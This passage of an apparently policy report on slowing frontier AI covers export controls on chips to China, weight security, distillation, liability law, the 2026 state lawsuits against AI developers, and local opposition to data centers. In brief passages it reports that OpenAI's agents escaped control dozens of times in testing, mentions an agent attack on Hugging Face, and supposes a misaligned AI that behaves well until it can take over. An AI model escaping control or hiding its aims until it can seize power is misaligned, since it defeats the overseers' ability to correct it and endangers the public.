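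The table assumes that the leader stops while the gap is still its original size. A control that has been in force for years would also have widened the gap. By the earlier formula for a leader that keeps moving, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where v is the leader's speed, a the follower's own research and δ the monthly rate of diffusion. Dividing by v gives the lead in months:

raw lead = (1 − a/v) / δ.

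With the values from the earlier worked example, this gives:

| Lasting change to the follower | Raw lead (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Own research halved | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| Own research stopped | 7.5 | Never catches up |
| Diffusion halved | 12.0 | 24.0 |

Even if chip controls stopped Chinese research completely, the measured lead over China would grow by only a month and a half, because Chinese developers could keep copying the leader. Most of the effect would appear only after the leader stopped and there was nothing new to copy. A small gap in test scores is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

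Halving the rate of diffusion doubles both the lead and the catch-up time, but the lead takes about ten months to grow halfway to its new size. A government that expects to need a pause in 2028 should therefore improve security well before then.

These results depend on how much of China's progress comes from copying, a share that is assumed to be 80 percent and has not been measured. If China copied nothing, chip controls would matter far more. A follower that had kept pace through its own research and then slowed to half speed would fall another month behind every two months.

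### American rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and BIS tightened the limits a year later. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes yearly updates to the controls until December 2024, followed by a long standstill under President Trump.

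In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system left by President Biden. That year it also blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and then allowed them again. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

BIS began tightening the controls again in 2026. On May 31, it confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer is in another country. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have exploited an 18-month gap in enforcement, though Trump officials dispute that the gap existed. A broader rule took effect on November 19. The main restrictions are now:

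| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell and comparable chips | No sales to China |
| H200 | Officials decide case by case whether to allow sales to China |
| Advanced chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad | License required |
| Advanced chips for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | License required |
| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | License required, except for qualifying American-owned buyers |
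| Chipmaking equipment for China | License required for advanced factories and listed companies |
| Model weights | No dedicated export control |

The November rule makes it much harder for Chinese companies to rent chips they can't buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies when a data center provides Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. In 100 days, those chips could train a model with about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the threshold at which developers must report to the European Commission.

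Linked data centers count as one, but a Chinese company might still rent smaller clusters from unconnected operators. Such clusters would be useful for experiments and for serving customers, but poorly suited to one large training run. Data centers that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or reduce their service.

Controls on equipment depend heavily on the buyer. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) calls them a patchwork that China evades with front companies, and notes that the United States has stricter restrictions than its allies. Ricketts is a sponsor of the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would also restrict five Chinese chip companies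 by name. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its own rules to their companies' products.

Congress may pass the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act this month as part of the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act would require security features that help detect smuggled chips (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*).

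A House committee had approved versions of all three bills by July (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The White House opposed them in August, according to Semafor. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave what Faisal describes as the last approval the bills needed to join the package. The House has separately passed a bill that would write controls on remote access into law.

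### Evidence that chips are scarce in China

China has a tenth of recent AI compute when chips are counted by location, but its developers can use more because they also rent chips abroad. Smuggling may also be large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, that is around a million H100s. The total computing power would be higher if many of the chips were newer. A single developer with all of them could reach Aguirre's proposed training cap of 10^27 operations in about a month, but they are probably spread among many buyers.

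Renting foreign compute also seems to have been important to Chinese developers. In the two weeks after the November rule took effect, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled. Some of it may resume once operators get licenses. SemiAnalysis also thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models in China and using foreign data centers for inference, so the rule could raise their costs without cutting off all their foreign compute.

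Enforcement has been slow. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. In November 2026 the criminal investigation was still open, and the Treasury secretary was complaining that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows more than sixfold in two years, so an investigation this long can end well after the chips were most useful.

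Despite these leaks, leading Chinese developers have complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took most of the company's resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research.

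Export controls have probably limited Chinese developers' compute substantially, though chip smuggling and rented compute show that a complete cutoff is unrealistic. Chinese developers' complaints about a shortage of compute for research are some evidence of this. A company that is behind has an obvious reason to blame a shortage, but the controls would be expected to cause one, and China's low domestic chip output makes the complaints more believable.

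### The case that controls backfired

Critics can point out that after four years of controls, Chinese developers are only four to eight months behind, and the gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. The shortage of chips encouraged those developers to find more efficient methods. Each sale Nvidia lost also left a customer for Huawei, which uses the revenue to develop better chips. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 to 50 percent in four years.

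Huang was defending his company's sales, but the concern about Chinese self-reliance is serious for anyone who wants to slow frontier AI. American influence over China's AI depends on China needing foreign chips and equipment. If controls delayed China's AI by a few months now but led China to develop an independent chip supply ten years earlier, a later compute cap would be much harder to enforce.

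However, China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made greater self-sufficiency an industrial goal the next year. The Chinese government would probably have steered customers toward Chinese chips as soon as they were good enough, whatever the US government did. Chinese chips are also still scarce. Huawei makes only a few percent as much AI compute as Nvidia.

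Amodei considers controls on chips and equipment a major contributor to America's lead. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible. If the controls have halved the compute Chinese developers would otherwise have, then by the earlier formula they have delayed those developers by six months in compute and perhaps two to six months in capability, before allowing for copying. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much compute the developers would have had without the controls.

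Whether export controls speed up Chinese self-reliance probably depends on the rules for chipmaking equipment. Banning Nvidia's chips gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market, and selling them good machines lets them supply it. Controls are therefore most likely to backfire when they restrict chips but leave gaps in the equipment rules. Closing those gaps first would be the better policy for delay, even if China still received some older AI chips.

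### Protecting weights and methods

Chip controls can take years to have much effect, while a thief might steal a model's weights in an afternoon. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Such a theft would wipe out the extra months in Gan's table. The follower would still need chips to run the model widely and train a successor, which is one reason to combine security with export controls.

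A developer can make theft harder by keeping weights on isolated machines, requiring several people to approve access, and limiting how fast data can leave those machines. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to transfer, giving guards time to notice. Answers to customers are much smaller, so the developer could send them through a separate channel. The limit would not stop someone who could copy the weights onto a drive inside the building.

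In June Amodei proposed that the law require frontier developers to meet strong security standards, stage regular attacks on their own systems and work with the government against major threats. The November export rule removed the Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced. Restoring the classification could stop a company from selling its most capable weights abroad but would do little against spies, so security standards seem more urgent.

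Algorithms are harder to protect than weights because researchers can remember them and take them to another job. A developer can divide a project so that few people know every part, and publish less about its methods. This also slows its own research, because colleagues can't easily check or build on one another's work. Companies dislike the delay, but it helps slow the frontier.

Safety research needs to reach the follower too, but a paper on controlling a model may reveal how its developer trained it. The AI Futures Project's publication rule, which lets companies withhold such details with permission, looks like a reasonable compromise. Reviewers would need to understand both the safety research and the training methods, and they would sometimes make the wrong decision.

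### Distillation

A follower can also learn from a stronger model without stealing it, through distillation. It can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, and it can also use the stronger model to grade answers or write practice problems. This costs far less than developing the same abilities through trial and error, although the follower still needs a capable model of its own to train.

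In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. A simple limit on each account that was low enough to stop such a campaign would therefore also block many legitimate customers.

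To detect distillation, developers can look for groups of accounts with similar questions, payment details or network addresses. They can also check customers' identities, refuse service to Chinese-owned companies and show only a summary of a model's reasoning. But identity checks discourage ordinary users, and hidden reasoning makes a model's answers harder to verify. A distiller can try to evade these measures by buying access through an intermediary or learning from a different developer's model. Once a distilled model's weights are public, other companies can learn from it without using the American service.

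These measures can slow distillation, but they are unlikely to end it while millions of people use the same models. Delaying public release would be more reliable, since customers can't distill a model before they have access to it. A three-month release review would delay the start of distillation by three months. The developer could keep using the model internally during that time, so the review might widen the American lead without slowing frontier development.

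### Controls and a later agreement

Export controls may make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the addition of the three bills to the defense package as a new escalation in the technology rivalry. After years under such restrictions, China could easily see a proposed pause as an attempt to keep it permanently behind.

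The conflict has already affected enforcement. Trump suggested in November that the Commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. In September, Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls as he met Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Still, the administration issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time this year. Controls strain the relationship but so far haven't ended talks between the two leaders.

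Gan's model of a joint pause shows how export controls could help or hurt an agreement. Each country might secretly resume development, so both pay for inspections, and they cooperate only while the inspections cost less than the agreement is worth to them. In the main example, cooperation is possible for almost 19 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would then take 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the countries could not sustain an agreement even at the start. By limiting China's compute, controls give inspectors more time to catch cheating.

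But controls could also make the United States more likely to win a race. In Gan's main example, each country would expect half the control over the world after a race. If the leader could expect 55 percent, cooperation would be possible for less than 11 months, because the weaker country would gain less from the agreement and have more reason to cheat. Gan chose the national values in this example, so it can't show which effect is larger in reality. But it suggests Washington should offer China more than a promise not to race, such as a guaranteed share of the benefits.

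Easier access to chips could be part of that offer. The United States has already treated sales of the H20 and H200 as negotiable, but if it permits them in return for money or trade concessions, it has less left to exchange for a pause. It would do better to relax controls in stages as China accepted inspections, and to supply chips only to data centers that both countries could monitor.

The tools for tracking chips could eventually be used for a treaty as well. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act, begins with an assessment of ways to verify chips reliably. But China would have little reason to trust devices that the United States designed to enforce a ban against it. A treaty would probably need devices that engineers from both countries could inspect, and time to install them before the pause began.

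## Liability and lawsuits as a brake

Courts can slow an AI developer without a treaty or a new agency, and sometimes without a new law. People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer, and so can a state. They can seek damages or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. The threat of a lawsuit may also make developers more careful before anything goes wrong.

### How liability slows a company

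A company's expected damages are the chance that it will have to pay, multiplied by the amount. A developer that cares only about money will keep testing a finished model as long as each extra month reduces expected damages by more than the profit lost by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn $200 million a month in profit. If the first month of tests cuts expected damages by $500 million, the second by $250 million and the third by $100 million, the developer releases the model after two months.

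Insurers can lengthen the delay by requiring an outside audit before they cover a model, or by charging more to cover riskier models. A lawsuit also takes money and staff time. Lawyers may advise a company not to redesign a product during the case, because the other side can present the change as evidence that the original was defective.

How much liability slows AI development depends largely on the legal rule. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and judges often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A company that took every such precaution owes nothing for accidents that happen anyway. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was. Both rules encourage companies to take care, but strict liability can also discourage them from going ahead with a project at all. Suppose a company would earn $30 million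 from a system that, after every reasonable precaution, still causes $50 million of expected harm to other people. It would go ahead under a negligence rule but not under strict liability, because it would then expect to lose $20 million.

US law applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law should treat frontier AI the same way.

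### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in Noema that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. The developer therefore has no financial reason to care whether the toll is one million or ten million.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay in advance for disasters too large for them to pay for afterward. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they add to compensation to punish or deter. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, the court would also charge for the much larger harm that the developer risked causing.

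Suppose that a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. If courts value each life at $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion and the expected harm $100 million. The developer and its insurers can pay at most $50 billion. The system also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss, a similar failure that someone stops after it has done $2 million of damage. To make the developer bear the full $100 million, the court has to add about $10 billion to the damages for the near miss:

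| Event | Chance | Harm | Expected payment now | Expected payment under Weil's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1 in 100 | $2 million | $20,000 | $99.5 million |
| Disaster | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | $500,000 | $500,000 |

A safeguard that costs $30 million and halves both chances would at present save the developer about $260,000, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Under Weil's rule, it would save $50 million.

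A developer could also spend $5 million on a patch that prevents the near miss but leaves the disaster just as likely, and avoid almost the whole charge. Weil recognizes this danger and wants punitive damages to depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger one, so that developers gain most from measures that reduce both.

Current American law would not allow the $10 billion award. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, names two obstacles: plaintiffs have to prove negligence, and the law tightly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In the example, that would mean at most about $18 million.

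The rule also depends on someone finding out about near misses. California's attorney general says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. If a near miss could cost $10 billion, companies would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet, so the rule would need mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection.

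### Disasters too large to charge for

Weil acknowledges that his rule deters only disasters that tend to follow smaller and more likely incidents. A misaligned AI that behaved well until it could take over might never cause such an incident.

Even when there are near misses, the charge can't exceed what the developer can pay. At $10 million per life, the extinction of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss. In the example, the largest charge the developer could expect is 1 percent of $50 billion, or $500 million, which covers an extinction risk of only about 1 in 160 million. A risk of 1 percent a month, the ceiling the AI Futures Project proposes for each company, would represent an expected loss of $800 trillion a month, about seven times the world's yearly output. Liability can therefore put a price on small chances of catastrophe, but not on chances as large as those that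 many supporters of a slowdown expect.

The slowness of lawsuits further weakens liability as a brake. Large product liability cases take years, while takeoff might take 18 months, so a company that expects to automate AI research by 2028 has little reason to fear a verdict in 2033.

Compulsory insurance would take effect before any harm occurred, and a strict requirement would work like a licensing rule, with insurers deciding what goes ahead. Weil's framework now includes insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). But Anthropic warned investors in October that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If so, a law requiring full coverage would force developers to stop, while one requiring only as much coverage as insurers could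 sell would leave the worst outcomes uninsured.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be more than a stopgap until regulation arrives. He favors it because it directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, who know their systems best. That is a good argument for ordinary accidents and moderate disasters, but preventing extinction has to rely mainly on regulation, because regulation can act before the harm occurs.

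### The lawsuits of 2026

American states have begun to sue over how developers build and test AI as well as over what their products do:

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Defendants | What the plaintiffs want |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Damages, profits, penalties, changes to the product |
| October 14 | Eight states, separately | OpenAI | Damages, penalties, changes to ChatGPT; in some cases, limits on self-improving models |
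| November 12 | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | A halt to developing or releasing new models |
| November 16 | California | OpenAI | Changes to its practices, penalties, profits |

Florida accuses OpenAI of negligence and deceptive trade practices, among other things, and wants to restrict the company's collection of data from children under 13 (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). The state is asking for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). If a court counted a million violations, the maximum would be $10 billion.

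Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), so resistance to AI companies extends beyond the Democratic Party. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI came before the states' suit.

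Some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). Such an order would work like a training license with a very high standard of evidence, and might stop development of these models for years.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging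 Face hack*.

The nonprofits ask for the most. They rely on California's unfair competition law and say the companies' dangerous models forced them to divert resources from other work (Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). If they won, one state judge would impose a pause on five of the leading developers. Judges usually prefer narrower orders that match a proven violation, and the companies would certainly appeal. California's request for better safeguards in testing seems much more likely to succeed, and would probably slow OpenAI's research by weeks rather than years.

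New laws could make suing easier. From December 9, 2026, the European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, so people can seek compensation for injuries from defective AI without proving negligence. In the US Senate, a 2025 bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. Another bill, by Cynthia Lummis, would instead protect some developers from lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. Congress has not enacted either bill.

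### What the payments have cost

The largest known AI copyright settlement had little effect on model development. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books it had copied from pirate libraries. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but did not have to withdraw any model. The payment would have bought about 48,000 H100s at 2025 prices, but Anthropic raised $13 billion from investors the same month. Even if the company had taken the entire payment out of a $13 billion compute budget, the formula for lost months gives a delay of only about a month, assuming its compute doubles every six months.

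Larger payments are possible. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers on its social networks, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That is about 9 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue and a quarter of what it spent that year on data centers and other long-term investments. It is also more than OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. A few judgments of that size could leave a developer with less money for training, though it might raise more from investors.

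Lawsuits have changed some products. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, after parents sued over their children's suicides. The music generator Udio stopped letting users download songs when it settled with Universal Music. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers this August, two months after Florida sued, though it was also under pressure from regulators and the public. These changes affect what customers can do with existing models, and no lawsuit is known to have delayed the training of a frontier model.

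### Insurers withdraw

Many insurers are excluding AI risks instead of setting safety conditions. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has written three exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The broadest removes a business's general liability coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI (Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By September, thousands of policies included such an exclusion, according to Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

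These policies mostly cover the businesses that use AI, not the developers. A hospital or an engineering firm that loses coverage may adopt AI more slowly or demand that the developer pay for any harm, which could reduce developers' income a little. An insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to inspect how anyone uses it, though some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead, which would give them a reason to check.

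### Light aircraft

American makers of small planes are a common example of an industry damaged by lawsuits. They shipped about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Their yearly liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1985, when they shipped about 2,000 planes. The liability cost per new plane rose from about $1,300 to $100,000.

In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old. Shipments of piston aircraft, the smallest kind, rose from just under 500 that year to more than 1,500 four years later, and manufacturers' research spending grew 150 percent, according to industry figures reported by Warwick. A congressional watchdog considered the law the most important cause of the recovery but credited the strong economy and new forms of shared ownership as well (FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation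 has helped GA manufacturing to recover*).

Liability probably explains less of the decline than the manufacturers claimed. Shipments had already fallen to about 4,300 by 1982, during a recession with very high interest rates. After the reform, the industry still sold only about a ninth as many piston planes as in 1978. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the law's effect from the economy's.

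To the extent that liability slowed the aircraft industry, it slowed safe and dangerous work alike. Manufacturers could be sued over nearly 95,000 existing planes in 1994, according to AOPA, the aircraft owners' association. They had to recover the costs of lawsuits through the prices of new planes, including safer ones, which gave pilots a reason to keep flying old ones. AI developers retire most models within a few years, so they are less likely to build up as much liability for old products, except from open-weight models, which they can't recall.

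### Medical implants

The evidence from medical implants is much stronger. In 1990 the jaw-implant maker Vitek went bankrupt after widespread implant failures, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Suppliers of plastics and silicone then began to withdraw from the whole implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, the two kinds at the center of the lawsuits.

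After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. The decline affected large and small firms and both valuable and minor inventions. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Weaker demand for implants therefore can't be the whole explanation. The suppliers' own plastics patents did not decline.

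Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents recovered gradually four to five years later. They did not rise above their expected level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed. Unlike a short pause in AI training, the restriction left no overhang for companies to use afterward. But it had blocked useful devices, such as heart valves and artificial joints, as well as any dangerous ones. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more a year.

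A similar withdrawal by AI's suppliers would slow developers far more than fines would. But DuPont gave up little by leaving the implant market, which was a tiny part of its business. Nvidia would lose most of its revenue if it stopped selling chips for AI, so it would probably pay for lawyers and insurance instead. A cloud company with many other customers might be quicker to refuse a risky training run.

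*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines lawsuits directly against manufacturers, using data on 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Major cases lasted about seven years on average. While one was under way, the firm being sued was about 40 percent less likely to submit a new product for approval in the same category. Its competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. This slowdown was better targeted than the one in the aircraft industry. Work in other categories did not suffer, new products resumed soon after the case ended, and devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer.

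However, the firms patented as much as before. They delayed products but kept inventing, much as AI developers could under a release license. Lawsuits over chatbots will probably have the same effect. Courts would have to impose costs directly on the research to slow it, as California is trying to do over OpenAI's tests.

Licensing could also weaken liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that medical devices approved under the strictest federal process were largely protected from suits under state law, and Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over such devices then fell. If Congress creates a license for frontier models, it would have to say that approval doesn't protect developers from lawsuits, or the license might remove the pressure that state courts now apply.

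## Electricity, permits and local opposition to data centers

In the United States, local and state officials have a large say in where data centers are built and how much electricity they get. A town council can block a data center, even though it can't regulate the training runs inside it. In 2026, many officials began rejecting data center proposals, usually for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI.

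### From land purchase to operation

A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Several steps run in parallel, and a delay in one can hold up the whole site.

| Step | Who can hold it up | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Town or county, neighbors who sue | Months, or years with a lawsuit |
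| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas |
| Transformers and switchgear | Manufacturers | Usually more than a year, 3 to 5 years for some parts |
| Gas turbines for on-site power | Manufacturers | Several years for late orders |
| Air permit for on-site power | State environmental agency | 5 months planned in one New Mexico case, at least 8 in practice |
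| Construction | Builders and suppliers | 10 to 11 months for a very fast 50 MW building |

Neighbors have the most influence at the zoning stage, though their victories aren't always final. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but the developer sued, the township settled, and construction began within weeks of the vote. Opponents can also sue. In August 2025 a Virginia judge threw out the rezoning for a huge data center campus in Prince William County, 20 months after the county approved it, because officials had not announced the hearing properly.

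The longest wait is usually for electricity, because the utility may have to build new lines and power plants first. Semafor's *US data centers sit dark as electrification lags* (2025) reported that one facility in Nvidia's hometown in California had waited six years for power by late 2025.

Water and taxes are easier problems for a rich company. Microsoft put $31 million into a water recycling plant in Quincy, Washington, and leased it to the city for $10 a year. Many states exempt servers from sales tax. At a 6 percent rate, that exemption is worth $600 million on $10 billion of equipment. Losing the exemption makes a site more expensive but doesn't stop anyone from building there, so a developer is more likely to choose another state than to wait.

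A campus that Oracle and the developer STACK are building in New Mexico shows how small obstacles add up. The companies planned two gas power plants and applied for permits as if each were a minor source of pollution, emitting less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The regulators received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute far less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May 2026 federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

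### Who counts blocked projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, publishes the most quoted figures. It counted at least 48 American projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, so the average project was about half as expensive as in 2025. The number of active opposition groups had more than doubled since the end of 2025, and they were present in 49 states.

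These totals combine blocked projects with delayed ones. Data Center Watch's first report, covering May 2024 to March 2025, separated them and found $18 billion in projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. The climate research firm Sightline also found mostly delays. Its database listed only nine canceled projects in February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late.

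A blocked project may reappear somewhere else. Developers often hold land in several places, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before the vote so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public defeat. They then try a friendlier county or file a new design. The headline totals don't show how often this happens.

A project can also be too speculative to count as a loss. Knuhtsen and colleagues take a project seriously once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a source of power and approved permits. Most canceled projects had not got that far. In the six months to spring 2026, SemiAnalysis changed its 2026 forecast by only about 1 percent for the data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those they rent. By contrast, many news outlets that spring repeated a claim, based on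 Sightline's data, that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled.

The two sides of this dispute, Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis, both sell their data. Data Center Watch's customers want to know about political risk, and SemiAnalysis's include investors in the construction boom. SemiAnalysis checks individual filings and satellite images, so its figures are the better guide to how much compute is missing. Data Center Watch is more useful for measuring how fast the opposition is growing.

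### State and local moratoriums

| Measure | Size covered | Duration | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's bill (vetoed April 24) | 20 MW or more | Until 2027 | None for a project at a former mill in Jay |
| New York's executive order (July 14) | 50 MW or more | Until an environmental review ends, in about a year | Applications already complete, local permits, sites mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research |
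| New York legislature's bill (passed June 4) | 20 MW or more | One year | Projects already under construction, similar uses |
| Texas audit (ordered August 3) | Probably 75 MW or more | Until the audit ends | Data centers already operating |
| Local moratoriums | Varies | Often 6 or 12 months | Varies, often projects with permits |
| Federal bill (pending) | Sites running AI at scale, and some others above 20 MW | Until Congress passes safeguards | Existing operations, but not upgrades |

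Maine nearly became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers. Its bill also set up a council to study how data centers affect the grid and electricity prices, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill but said she would have signed a version that exempted a project in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). The moratorium would hardly have affected AI, since developers had less than 5 MW planned in the whole state.

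In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for large data centers. The order lasts until another agency finishes a review of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid. Projects that need only local approvals can still go ahead, but a project that plans its own gas plant probably can't, because the environmental agency issues air permits.

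The legislature had already passed a stricter bill. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes a one-year halt to state permits starting at 20 MW, and DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) adds that the bill has renewable energy and labor requirements for sites as small as 5 MW. A developer that shrinks a project to 49 MW to escape the order could still fall under the bill. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reports that on December 2 the bill was on its way to Hochul and many upstate residents wanted her to sign it.

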